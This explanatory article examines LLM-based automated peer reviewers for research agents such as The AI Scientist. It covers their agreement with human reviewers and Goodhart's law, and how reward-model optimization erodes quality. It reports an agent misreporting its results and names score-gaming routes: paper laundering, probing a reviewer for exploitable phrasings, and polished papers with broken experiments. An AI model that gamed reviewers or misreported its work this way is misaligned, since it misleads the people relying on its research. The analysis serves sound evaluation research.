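# Automated Peer Reviewers as a Gameable Target for AI Research Agents

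## Research agents and the automated reviewers that score their papers

A research agent is a system built on a language model that proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes papers with little human help. Most research agents work on machine learning, where experiments are computer programs and need no laboratory. Because these agents can write papers faster than people can read them, their builders often add an automated reviewer, a language model that reads a paper and returns a written review and scores in the format of a scientific conference. The scores cost little to produce, and builders use them to compare agents, choose among papers and decide what an agent should write next. But a paper can score highly without being good science, and an agent rewarded for high scores may come to write more papers of that kind.

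### How a conference reviews papers

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. Authors submit a paper by a deadline, several reviewers read it independently, the authors may respond in a rebuttal, and the reviewers discuss the paper. An area chair, a senior reviewer, then weighs the reviews in a meta-review that leads to a decision to accept or reject. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to automate nearly all of these stages.

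The two most relevant conferences here are NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). NeurIPS reviewers rate a paper's soundness (whether the methods and evidence support the claims), presentation and contribution, state their confidence, and give an overall score from 1 to 10. A 4 means borderline reject, a 5 borderline accept and a 6 weak accept, and accepted papers average about 6. The main conferences accept 20 to 30% of submissions. Their workshops, which take preliminary work, accept a much larger share.

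Human reviewers often disagree. In 2021 the NeurIPS organisers sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. One committee accepted 206 of these papers, and the other accepted only 99 of them. This level of agreement is the baseline for any claim that a machine reviews "as well as people".

### The AI Scientist, step by step

The AI Scientist is a research agent that Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built with academic partners. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, described the first version. A person supplies a template, which is a small working program that trains a model on a standard task. The system then goes through four steps:

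1. **Ideas.** A language model proposes research directions, each with an experimental plan and the model's own ratings for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. The prompt includes an archive of earlier ideas. A search of the literature removes ideas too close to existing work.
2. **Experiments.** A coding assistant edits the template, runs up to five rounds of experiments, tries to repair whatever crashes, and keeps notes on the results.
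3. **Write-up.** The assistant fills in a blank conference paper section by section from the notes and plots, searches for references, and cuts repetition.
4. **Review.** The automated reviewer takes the finished manuscript and returns scores, strengths, weaknesses and a decision.

The whole process cost less than $15 per paper. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) removed the template. It writes its code from scratch and explores many variants of an experiment as a branching tree. After each stage, a language model picks the best branch to carry forward, and another model that can process images flags unclear plots. Language models therefore judge the work at several points before the final review, though only the final reviewer gives anything like a conference score.

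*Nature* published the combined work in March 2026 as *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The preprint (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) has the same title but lists the authors in a different order. It includes the long supplement, which contains most of the detail about the reviewer.

### How the reviewer is built

The reviewer is a general-purpose OpenAI model, GPT-4o in 2024 and o4-mini for the *Nature* paper, given a prompt but no training for the job. The prompt tells the model it is a researcher reviewing for a prestigious venue, and includes the NeurIPS reviewer guidelines and the text of the paper. The program runs this prompt five times, and the reviews differ because the model samples its words with some randomness. The same model, prompted as an area chair, then combines the reviews into one meta-review and makes a decision.

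Combining five reviews from one model averages out the randomness, but the reviews will tend to miss the same things, so they are not much like reviews from five different reviewers. In 2024 the extra reviews reduced the variance of the scores without making the decisions much more accurate. With o4-mini they did seem to help, raising one accuracy measure from 72% to 77% in a small test with error margins of about ten points either way.

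The reviewer also sees only the manuscript, with no access to the code or experiment logs, and it does no literature search. Yamada and colleagues defend this on the grounds that human reviewers usually work the same way, which is true. But a research agent writes up its own experiments, and sometimes it misreports them. In a paper on image-style generative models that Lu and colleagues examined closely in 2024, the agent described a rise in an error measure from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement", although a higher error is worse. It also named graphics chips that it had not used. A careful reader of the manuscript could have caught the misreported number, though not the wrong chips. The automated reviewer mentioned neither. It reasonably criticized the simple datasets and the amount of computation required, but it also faulted the explanation of an "autoencoder aggregator", a component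 that appears in neither the idea nor the code that Lu and colleagues print for that paper. It gave the paper an overall score of 5 and a decision to reject.

### Checking the reviewer against real decisions

To validate the reviewer, the team ran it on papers submitted to ICLR, which publishes its rejections as well as its acceptances, and compared its decisions with the conference's. Their headline measure is balanced accuracy:

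$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{accepted papers the reviewer accepts}}{\text{all accepted papers}} + \frac{\text{rejected papers the reviewer rejects}}{\text{all rejected papers}}\right)$$

Plain accuracy is a misleading measure of an automated reviewer because most papers are rejected. A reviewer that rejects every paper is right 65% of the time on the older ICLR papers, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss.

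| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Plain accuracy | Rejected papers it accepts | Accepted papers it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 66% | 73% | 17% | 52% |
| GPT-4o reviewer, ICLR 2022 papers | 65% | 66% | 31% | 39% |
| o4-mini reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 papers | 69% | 65% | 45% | 17% |
| o4-mini reviewer, ICLR 2025 papers | 66% | 63% | 52% | 17% |

The 2025 papers are the cleaner test because they appeared after the model's training data ended, so it cannot have seen the decisions. The fall from 69% to 66% may reflect some memorised decisions in the older set, but it is within the margin of error. On this measure, the reviewer performs about as well as a second human committee, as Lu and colleagues claim.

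The two right-hand columns, though, show that the human committee was much stricter than the o4-mini reviewer. The human committee rejected half of the papers that the other committee had accepted, and accepted few of those that the other committee had rejected. The o4-mini reviewer accepts about half of the papers that ICLR rejected, roughly three times the human rate. Balanced accuracy hides this difference because it weighs both kinds of error equally. When a research agent produces many weak papers and a few decent ones, accepting the weak ones is probably the worse error.

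The reviewer's leniency depends heavily on its prompt. It accepted 45% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, but only 18% when the team added an instruction to reject in cases of doubt. An instruction to accept in cases of doubt raised the figure to 88%. The choice of model matters as much. In the 2024 tests, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted 95% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, until the team raised its pass mark to 8. An acceptance from an automated reviewer therefore means little unless one knows how strict its builders made it.

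The team acknowledges two further problems with the comparison. The human figures come from NeurIPS and the machine figures from ICLR, because no single conference offers both kinds of data. Also, the accepted papers in the ICLR set were final versions, revised after review, while the rejected ones were original submissions. Yamada and colleagues call the possible bias slight, but a reviewer that responded only to polish would do better than chance on such a set.

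The automated reviewers' scores, as opposed to their decisions, agree only weakly with human ones. In 2024 the correlation between the GPT-4o reviewer's score and the average human score was 0.18 (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none). The correlation between two human reviewers of the same paper was 0.14, so the GPT-4o reviewer did no worse than people, but both correlations are too low to make either kind of score a good optimisation target.

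### The 2025 workshop submission

The team also submitted three of the agent's papers to human reviewers at an ICLR 2025 workshop, I Can't Believe It's Not Better, with the organisers' consent. The workshop welcomes negative results and accepted about 70% of its submissions. Its reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the agent's papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the other two fell below it. The team withdrew the top-scoring paper, as agreed beforehand. According to Lu and colleagues, the organisers said that they would in all likelihood have accepted it. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) adds that the organisers never wrote a meta-review, so they could in theory still have rejected it.

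People selected the papers but did not edit them. For the accepted paper, the team chose one of 25 ideas, one of eight experimental attempts and one of 24 write-ups. Yamada and colleagues (2025) disclosed this. They wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that passes review, and left measuring its success rate for later. Even with this selection, the acceptance rate of one in three was below the workshop's average.

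The paper tested a penalty that was supposed to help a small neural network combine familiar pieces in new ways. As the manuscript describes it, the penalty is

$$L = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\lVert h_{t+1}-h_t\rVert^2$$

where $h_t$ is the network's internal state after step $t$ of an input with $T$ steps. Large jumps between steps cost more. The paper reports that the penalty did not help, and the workshop reviewers liked the clear negative result, though they asked why anyone should have expected it to work. Idle Words' *The Promises and Pitfalls of AI Scientists*, a researcher's blog post, answers that there was no reason to. A state that never changes makes the penalty zero, and a network in that condition ignores its input altogether. The post gives the paper 2 out of 10. The team's own inspection found more: the code applied the penalty to the input representations instead of the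 internal state, and about 57% of the test data also appeared in the training data. The workshop scores reflect none of this. One of the two reviews that the team published, a 6, came with a confidence of 2, which on that form means the reviewer quite likely misunderstood central parts of the paper.

Jodi Schneider, an information scientist outside the project, said in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* that a mediocre graduate student could also get one paper in three into such a venue. Jeff Clune, one of the project's senior researchers, called the papers "okay but not great".

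The automated reviewer, using its usual conference prompt, rated all three papers below the acceptance bar, which matches the team's own view that none belonged at the main conference. After the team adjusted the prompt to workshop standards, the reviewer passed only the paper that the human reviewers had favoured. This agreement is encouraging, but the sample is only three papers.

### Three uses of a score

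The *writer* is the model that produces or rewrites a paper, and the *reviewer* is the model that scores it. The score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for scientific quality. People use this proxy in three ways.

**Reporting** means publishing the score as a result. Lu and colleagues found that the reviewer gives higher scores to papers written by newer language models, which Sakana AI called a "scaling law" when it announced the *Nature* article. Reported scores can be wrong. The 2024 preprint claimed that some papers exceeded the acceptance threshold of a top conference, as judged by its GPT-4o reviewer, whose highest score was 6. The 2026 supplement covers the same three research areas and the same four writing models, but its o4-mini reviewer scored no paper above 5, so the claim does not hold under that reviewer. The papers did not change in response to either reviewer, so this is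 an ordinary measurement error.

**Filtering** means producing several papers and keeping those with the highest scores. This favours both good papers and papers that the reviewer happens to overrate. The more papers there are to choose from, the more likely the agent is to keep an overrated one.

**Steering** means feeding the reviewer's score or comments back to change what the writer produces next. The feedback can go into the writer's prompt or be used to train the writer. In training, the reviewer acts as a *reward model*, a model whose scores serve as the training signal for another model. Wu and colleagues describe one such system, CycleResearcher. Steering puts the most pressure on the score because the writer can move towards whatever the reviewer overrates, instead of only producing overrated papers by chance.

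The AI Scientist's design includes all three. Reviews were meant to decide which ideas entered the archive, and the archived ideas and their scores were meant to shape later ideas. In the 2024 experiments, however, the team saved time by generating all the ideas without waiting for reviews, so the scores never fed back. The team saw no loss of quality, as measured by the average review score. People, not the reviewer, chose the workshop papers. The published scores of The AI Scientist therefore served mostly to report results, and they are little evidence of how its reviewer would perform if a system were optimizing for its scores.

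In practice, reporting easily becomes filtering. Lu and colleagues used the reviewer to compare configurations of their agent, which is reporting. A team that then keeps the highest-scoring configuration has started to filter, even if it never discards a paper.

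## What an automated reviewer's score measures

People who call an automated reviewer accurate may mean any of three things. *Agreement* means that its scores resemble those human reviewers give the same papers. *Consistency* means that a paper's score stays about the same when someone reruns the reviewer, rewords its instructions or swaps in another language model. *Validity* means that higher scores go with better science. Experiments can measure agreement and consistency directly, but not validity, because there is no independent record of how good each paper is. Yet the builder of a research agent needs the reviewer to be valid before rewarding the agent for its scores.

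A reviewer's scores can be consistent without being valid. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the NeurIPS programme in 2014, give an example in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). If two committees both chose papers by the number of references, their decisions would be consistent but wrong. A reviewer that gives the same paper a 4 and then a 7 must be wrong at least once, but one that gives it the same score every time may just be repeating a mistake.

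### How noisy the human yardstick is

Human reviewers seem to measure a paper's quality only roughly, so agreement with them is not strong evidence that an automated reviewer's score is valid. In the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, two committees judged the same papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that they disagreed on whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Each committee accepted about 22.7% of the papers. If both had accepted papers at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, so the actual disagreement rate was about a third lower than chance.

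The committees disagreed most about the top papers. They picked 29 and 25 papers for talks or other special mention, and only three papers were on both lists. When the organisers later asked the senior reviewers about the split decisions, 48% of the answers described a borderline paper. In other cases one committee had found an incorrect proof or a methodological flaw that the other had missed, so some of the disagreements had a right answer.

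Cortes and Lawrence tried to estimate how much of a score is personal opinion. They modelled each score as a sum:

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is reviewer $j$'s score for paper $i$, $f_i$ is the part shared by all reviewers of the paper, $b_j$ is the reviewer's general generosity or harshness, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. After they removed $b_j$, the shared and personal parts contributed almost equally to the variation in scores (variances of 1.28 and 1.27). They call the shared part objective quality, but that name claims too much, because the shared part covers anything reviewers have in common, which could include a preference for long tables of results.

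As an outside check, they counted the papers' citations seven years later. The correlation between review scores and citations was 0.05 among the 414 accepted papers, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers they could trace. Citations are a flawed measure of quality, and correlations shrink when a sample includes only papers that scored well. Still, the reviewers seem to have been better at spotting weak papers than at ranking strong ones, and an automated reviewer that copied human scores perfectly would have the same limitation.

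### AI reviewers agree with one another

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 ICLR 2026 submissions. They compared the two models' scores with each other and with those of the conference's human reviewers.

| Two scores for the same paper | Correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and Claude | 0.49 |
| Either model and a human | 0.15 |
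| GPT-5.1 and a human | 0.26 |
| Claude and a human | 0.12 |
| Two humans, same 60 papers | 0.14 |
| Two humans, all ICLR 2026 papers | 0.18 |

A correlation of 0.15 with human scores is low, but two humans' scores correlated no more strongly with each other, as in the 2024 tests of The AI Scientist's reviewer. Noise in human scores also limits how high the correlation can be. In the model above, if we set aside how generous each reviewer is in general, the scores of a machine that reported $f_i$ exactly would have a correlation of only √0.14, or about 0.37, with a single human's scores.

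The correlation of 0.49 between the two models is harder to interpret. If the models detect the same quality that humans do, with less noise, their correlation with a human should be about √(0.49 × 0.14), or 0.26. GPT-5.1 reaches that figure and Claude falls well short, but 60 papers are too few to show whether this explanation is right. Baumann and colleagues think it more likely that the models share biases from similar training. The correlations alone cannot rule out either explanation, so agreement between two AI reviewers is weak evidence that they are right.

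The models also gave much higher scores than humans did. GPT-5.1 averaged 7.3 and Claude 6.1, while the human average was 4.3, on a scale where 4 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it. Both models were instructed to keep "incredibly high standards". Inflation is a separate problem from disagreement, because subtracting three points from every GPT-5.1 score would remove the inflation without changing the papers' ranking.

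To see how well scores predict acceptance, Baumann and colleagues turned to the reviews that people had actually submitted to ICLR 2026. Detection software had labelled 21% of the 75,800 reviews as fully AI-generated. Their measure was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which has a simple meaning. Pick one accepted and one rejected paper at random, and let $s_{\text{acc}}$ and $s_{\text{rej}}$ be their scores. Then

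$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{acc}} > s_{\text{rej}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{acc}} = s_{\text{rej}})$$

A random ranking gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On the 8,015 papers with at least one human review and one AI review, the average human score reached 0.822 and the average AI score 0.710.

Part of that gap probably arises because most reviews were human, and an average of several scores is steadier than a single score. On the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the figures were 0.798 and 0.751. The comparison is also somewhat circular, because area chairs read the reviews before making the decisions that the scores are supposed to predict. A reviewer who had a model write the text may still have chosen the score. The comparison favours human scores, but it is weaker evidence about the judgement of AI reviewers than the headline figures suggest.

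### Similar reviews

AI reviews of the same paper also read more alike than human reviews do. Baumann and colleagues used a program that turns each review into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar content and wording. They then measured how close the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. For two reviews of the same paper, the average similarity was 0.811 between humans and 0.882 between the models. When they compared only the weaknesses and questions, the average fell to 0.658 for humans but only to 0.835 for the models.

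Reviews of different papers were also similar, with an average similarity of 0.470 for humans, 0.553 for Claude and 0.646 for GPT-5.1. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers.

Some of this effect is an artefact of the set-up. Both models worked from one fixed prompt with a rigid template, and the comparison across papers sets a single model against many people, who would naturally vary more. Among the real ICLR reviews, where people presumably used many prompts and models, the gap remained but was much smaller than in the simulation (0.486 for AI-generated reviews and 0.467 for the rest). No stock phrase appeared in even 1% of the reviews. Two reviews can also use similar language and reach different verdicts.

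Using different AI models may only partly fix the weakness of taking several reviews from one model. Three AI reviews that raise the same objection may contain little more information than a single review.

### Agreement depends on the model and the prompt

The figures so far come from a few models and prompts. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) varied both, using 984 papers from ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system shared by the main language technology conferences. About a third of the papers had been rejected. Reviewers in this system give each paper an overall score from 1 to 5 in half-point steps.

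Five models each reviewed the papers under five prompts, which ranged from a one-line request to a long set of guidelines with the persona of a strict senior reviewer. The best combination used GPT-5.4 and reached a correlation of 0.276 with human scores, close to the 0.312 between humans. GPT-5.4's average correlation across all five prompts was 0.180. No prompt was consistently best, and the one-line request did surprisingly well. The 0.276 is somewhat optimistic because Hatzel and colleagues could identify the best prompt only by comparing its scores with the human ones, and a builder without human scores for the papers would have to guess which prompt to use.

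Correlation also ignores whether scores are too high or too low overall. Every model's scores were further from the human scores, on average, than those of a program that gives every paper 2.5. The best model was off by 0.70 points and the program by 0.64. Giving every paper the same score is useless for choosing between papers, but the result shows how much a reviewer's rating depends on the measure used.

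An automated reviewer could also match human scores without giving the same reasons. Even GPT-5.4-mini, which did best at matching reasons, mentioned fewer than half of the weaknesses human reviewers raised.

Hatzel and colleagues also ran three models three times each on the same papers with the same prompts. At least one run gave a different score for 36.9% of papers. Qwen 3.6 was by far the least consistent, with scores that changed for between half and 85% of papers depending on the prompt, and Llama 3.3 was the most consistent. Yet averaged over prompts, Qwen agreed best with humans and Llama agreed worst. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a builder who picks the most consistent reviewer may be picking the one that agrees least with people.

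### Weaker papers get too much credit

Research agents still produce many weak papers, so it matters how automated reviewers score them. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 898 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR and concluded that language models systematically overrate weaker submissions. The size of the error varies widely by model. Llama 3.3 scored NeurIPS 2022 papers 2.43 points above the human average, while GPT-5.4 scored ICLR papers about half a point below it. Even in research areas where the models looked well calibrated on average, their scores for individual papers ranged from about two points below the human score to four above.

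An earlier study by an overlapping team, *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), shows how the error varies with paper quality. The team had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers. The model scored ICLR papers 2.48 points higher than human reviewers did when the human average was 3.5, and 0.34 points lower when it was 7.5. It gave 479 of 500 rejected ICLR papers a score of at least 5, which Zhu and colleagues treated as the minimum for acceptance.

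That last figure overstates the problem, since 5 is a lenient threshold and many of the same papers would probably have passed it on human scores. Some of the pattern is also statistical, because papers with a very low human average include some that drew unusually harsh reviewers, and a second human committee would rate those higher too. But GPT-5-mini also never scored below 3 on the papers that humans rated 2.5 or less. If a reviewer gives bad papers middling scores, an agent has little reason to prefer a mediocre paper to a bad one.

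### A reviewer that counts words

Suppose an automated reviewer has an AUC of 0.85 on ordinary conference submissions, a little better than the human scores in Baumann and colleagues' comparison. Whether it is wise to reward a research agent for high scores from this reviewer depends on how the reviewer reaches that AUC.

In the Review Arcade data, the lengths of rejected papers spread almost evenly between 4,000 and 9,000 words, while accepted papers cluster around 7,500. A program that scored papers only by how close they were to 7,500 words would therefore predict acceptance better than chance, and it would always give the same paper the same score. Its predictions would probably improve if it also counted references and comparison tables and measured the fluency of the English, but it would still not check whether any conclusion followed from its experiment.

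Features like these accompany good work because people who run many careful experiments have more to report and usually take the same care over the write-up. Adding 2,000 words to a thin paper raises its score without improving the research.

No test on ordinary papers can reliably distinguish a reviewer that counts words from one that understands experiments, because length and quality tend to rise together in those papers. Distinguishing them requires papers that break this pattern, such as a polished paper with a broken experiment or a clumsy one with a sound result, and conference archives contain relatively few of these. An agent trained on the score has an incentive to write polished papers with broken experiments, since polish is easier to produce than a sound result. Rewarding the score therefore changes which papers get written, and an AUC measured on earlier papers may not hold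 for the new ones.

AI reviewers do raise technical objections, but the topics of their comments are a poor guide to what changes their scores. Li and colleagues found that nearly all their models criticized clarity less often than humans did, and that several criticized missing reproduction details more often. A model can still reward fluent prose without mentioning it, and Baumann and colleagues raised AI scores with paper laundering, a fully automatic cosmetic rewrite.

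Human reviewers respond to presentation too. In the 2014 data, the score that best predicted an accepted paper's citations was the reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, and Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing explains this. Human scores would therefore be an imperfect target as well, although clarity is a real virtue in a paper. But a trick that works on one human reviewer may fail on the next, and an agent can't test thousands of drafts on a human panel to learn what it likes.

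A language model writes fluent paragraphs and fills in every expected section whether or not its experiments worked. Polish is therefore probably a much weaker sign of careful work in papers by research agents than in papers by people, even if no one has optimized the agents' papers for the reviewer's score. An automated reviewer's accuracy on ICLR submissions may not carry over to agents' papers at all.

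## Goodhart's law applied to reviewer scores

Goodhart's law is best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a pattern in economic data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Hatzel and colleagues apply the law to peer review and warn that even if AI reviews track quality now, they may stop doing so once authors write to score well on them.

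Neither wording makes clear how bad the collapse is. The link between score and quality may only weaken, so that choosing papers by score helps less than expected, or it may reverse, so that papers get worse as their scores rise.

### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimization breaks the link between a goal and its proxy.

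*Regressional Goodhart* is selection on noise, as when filtering keeps a paper that the reviewer happened to overrate. Any imperfect score has this problem.

In *extremal Goodhart*, selecting for high scores leads to papers unlike those used to check the score. Suppose that conference papers with more ablations (experiments that remove one component of a method at a time) tend to be better, and that a reviewer gives them higher scores. This may work well for papers with two to ten ablations, but an agent can produce a paper with sixty, and at that point more ablations may no longer indicate a better paper.

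*Causal Goodhart* means acting on a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it. Careful authors hedge their claims because they know the limits of their evidence. After Baumann and colleagues laundered papers, the papers contained more hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests". The rewrites changed other things too, so the hedges may not explain the higher scores, but adding them did not make the experiments more careful.

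*Adversarial Goodhart* requires a second party with its own goals. An author who knows which model a conference uses can run the same model and try different phrasings until one exploits a mistake it makes. Manheim and Garrabrant include cases where the incentive itself creates the conflict, as in the story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. A writer trained only on reviewer scores has a similar incentive to raise the score without improving the paper.

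According to *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the online post where Garrabrant first set out the four mechanisms, causal Goodhart disappears if one only picks among existing options. Filtering the output of a fixed writer therefore mainly risks regressional and extremal Goodhart, while steering the writer also risks causal and adversarial Goodhart.

### A score as quality plus error

The simplest model treats a paper's score $S$ as its quality $Q$ plus an error $E$:

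$$S = Q + E$$

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse proxies in general this way. If the error is unrelated to quality, the correlation between score and quality is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}, \qquad \varepsilon^2 = \frac{\text{Var}(E)}{\text{Var}(Q)}$$

The correlation between AI and human scores in the previous section was 0.15, which means that the variance of the error is 43 times the variance of quality. At a correlation of 0.5, it is three times.

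Now suppose that quality and error both follow normal distributions, the familiar bell curve. Let $z_S$ and $z_Q$ be a paper's score and quality, each measured in standard deviations from its own average. Then the expected quality of a paper with a given score is

$$\mathbb{E}[z_Q \mid z_S] = \rho\, z_S$$

If reviewer scores are normally distributed, an agent that keeps the highest-scoring of 100 papers raises its score by about 2.5 standard deviations on average. If the correlation between reviewer scores and human judgment is 0.15, the expected human judgment rises by 0.15 × 2.5, or about 0.4 standard deviations.

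| Papers written, best one kept | Gain in AI score | Gain in human judgment, correlation 0.15 | Gain in human judgment, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.38 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.49 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.58 | 1.93 |

In the NeurIPS 2014 data, individual human scores had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so the gain of 0.38 standard deviations would be about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale. *CycleResearcher* (2024) shows a gap in the same direction. Its best-of-100 papers averaged 7.0 from the AI reviewer and 4.8 from human experts.

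In this model, more selection always helps a little. The highest-scoring paper is still the best bet, but it is a mistake to take its score at face value. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat, because anyone who knows the correlation between score and quality can use Bayes' rule to correct the estimate. The correction gives the builder realistic expectations but doesn't change which paper ranks first. A second reviewer with independent errors would also give an estimate that selection hasn't inflated, although two AI reviewers probably share many of their errors.

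### What the worked example assumes

The correlation of 0.15 is with a single person's noisy score, and even a perfect measure of reviewers' shared judgment would reach only the 0.37 estimated earlier. The AI reviewer's correlation with that shared judgment would then be 0.15 / 0.37, or 0.4, and selecting the best of 100 papers by its scores would gain a full standard deviation of shared judgment. The gain in points is the same as in the worked example, but it is more standard deviations because shared judgment varies less from paper to paper than single scores do. Selection is therefore less futile than the worked example's gain of 0.4 standard deviations suggests, provided that shared judgment mostly reflects quality and not shared taste.

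AI reviewers also tend to overrate weak papers, so their errors depend on quality. But if score and quality are jointly normal, the formula for expected quality still holds for any correlation between them, whatever produced it.

A more doubtful assumption is that a correlation measured across different papers also applies to drafts of the same paper. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested the equivalent assumption for chat answers, with four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing by the judge's score captured 21% of the gain from perfect selection. In the normal model this share equals the correlation, so a builder who relied on the overall figure would have expected 47%.

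Ties added to the problem. The judge gave both answers the same score in about two thirds of comparisons, even though it could use any score from 0 to 100. Asking it to compare two answers directly raised the captured share from 21% to 61% in a best-of-two test, though some of the pairs were easy. A reviewer that gives whole numbers from 1 to 10 may well produce even more ties. When an agent chooses among 24 write-ups of one experiment, the drafts share their data and differ mostly in presentation, so a score that tracks quality across papers may be of little help in choosing which draft to keep.

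Normality is the assumption that decides whether selection can do harm.

### Rare, large errors

Suppose a reviewer's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality on ordinary papers, but one draft in 1,000 contains something that makes the reviewer give the top score regardless of quality. These drafts are of average quality. With 100 drafts, there is a 10% chance that at least one is such a draft, which lowers the expected gain in quality from picking the top-scoring draft from 1.25 to 1.13 standard deviations. With 1,000 drafts, the chance is 63% and the gain is 0.60. With 10,000 drafts, which cost the builder a hundred times as much as 100, such a draft is almost always selected and the gain is practically zero.

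The mathematical version of this example uses *heavy-tailed* errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the errors get larger. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently heavier tails, the expected quality of papers above a score threshold falls back toward the average for all papers as the threshold rises. With light-tailed errors, such as normal ones, expected quality keeps rising as long as quality has no upper limit. This is because an extreme score usually requires both a good paper and a large positive error when errors are normal, whereas a single enormous error is enough when they are heavy-tailed.

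Heavy tails can also reverse the ranking among the best-scoring papers. Papers just above the threshold mostly got there by being good, while those far above it mostly got there through a huge scoring error, so a higher score predicts lower quality. For errors that follow a power law, a common kind of heavy tail, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping at least a share $\varepsilon$ of candidates. When the correlation between score and quality is 0.9, that means keeping the top 49%. When it is 0.5, every candidate would be kept.

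Quality can even fall below where it started if the largest scoring errors favour the worst papers. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) construct a case where optimizing the proxy drives the goal to its minimum. A peer-review equivalent would be invented data that looks cleaner than any real result. In the normal case, which they call *benign*, the correlation between score and quality goes to zero among top scorers, but expected quality keeps rising.

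It is unclear which case applies to automated reviewers. Kwa and colleagues found scores consistent with light tails in two reward models for chat answers, but a model that reviews papers may behave differently. They also note that bounded rewards can prevent the catastrophic outcome, and a scale from 1 to 10 rules out unlimited errors. But the cap does not help in the example of the flawed drafts, because a flawed draft only has to outscore the honest ones.

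### Overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall of true quality in an experiment at OpenAI. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, optimized a language model's answers against the smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model.

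They measured optimization pressure by how far the optimized model $\pi$ had moved from the starting model $\pi_0$, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x) \log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}, \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$$

The divergence is zero if both models give every output $x$ the same probability, and it grows as the optimized model gives more probability to outputs that the starting model rarely produces. For best-of-n selection it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 3.6 for the best of 100 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. Ties can make the actual divergence lower, because writing more drafts changes little once several already share the top score.

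The gain in gold score $R$ followed one formula for best-of-n selection and another for reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on the proxy score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly it erodes, and both depend on the reward model. Under best-of-n, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed that it held with up to 60,000.

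Normal errors alone cannot produce the fall, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to extremal Goodhart. At first the higher-scoring answers are mostly better, but further optimization leads to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are less reliable. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, which fits this explanation. Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to be capable of adversarial strategies, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that are.

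KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning had a far larger divergence than best-of-n selection for a similar change in quality. But the shape of the curve relating quality to KL divergence seems fairly general. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferred and rejected outputs, without a separate reward model.

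### Finding the turning point

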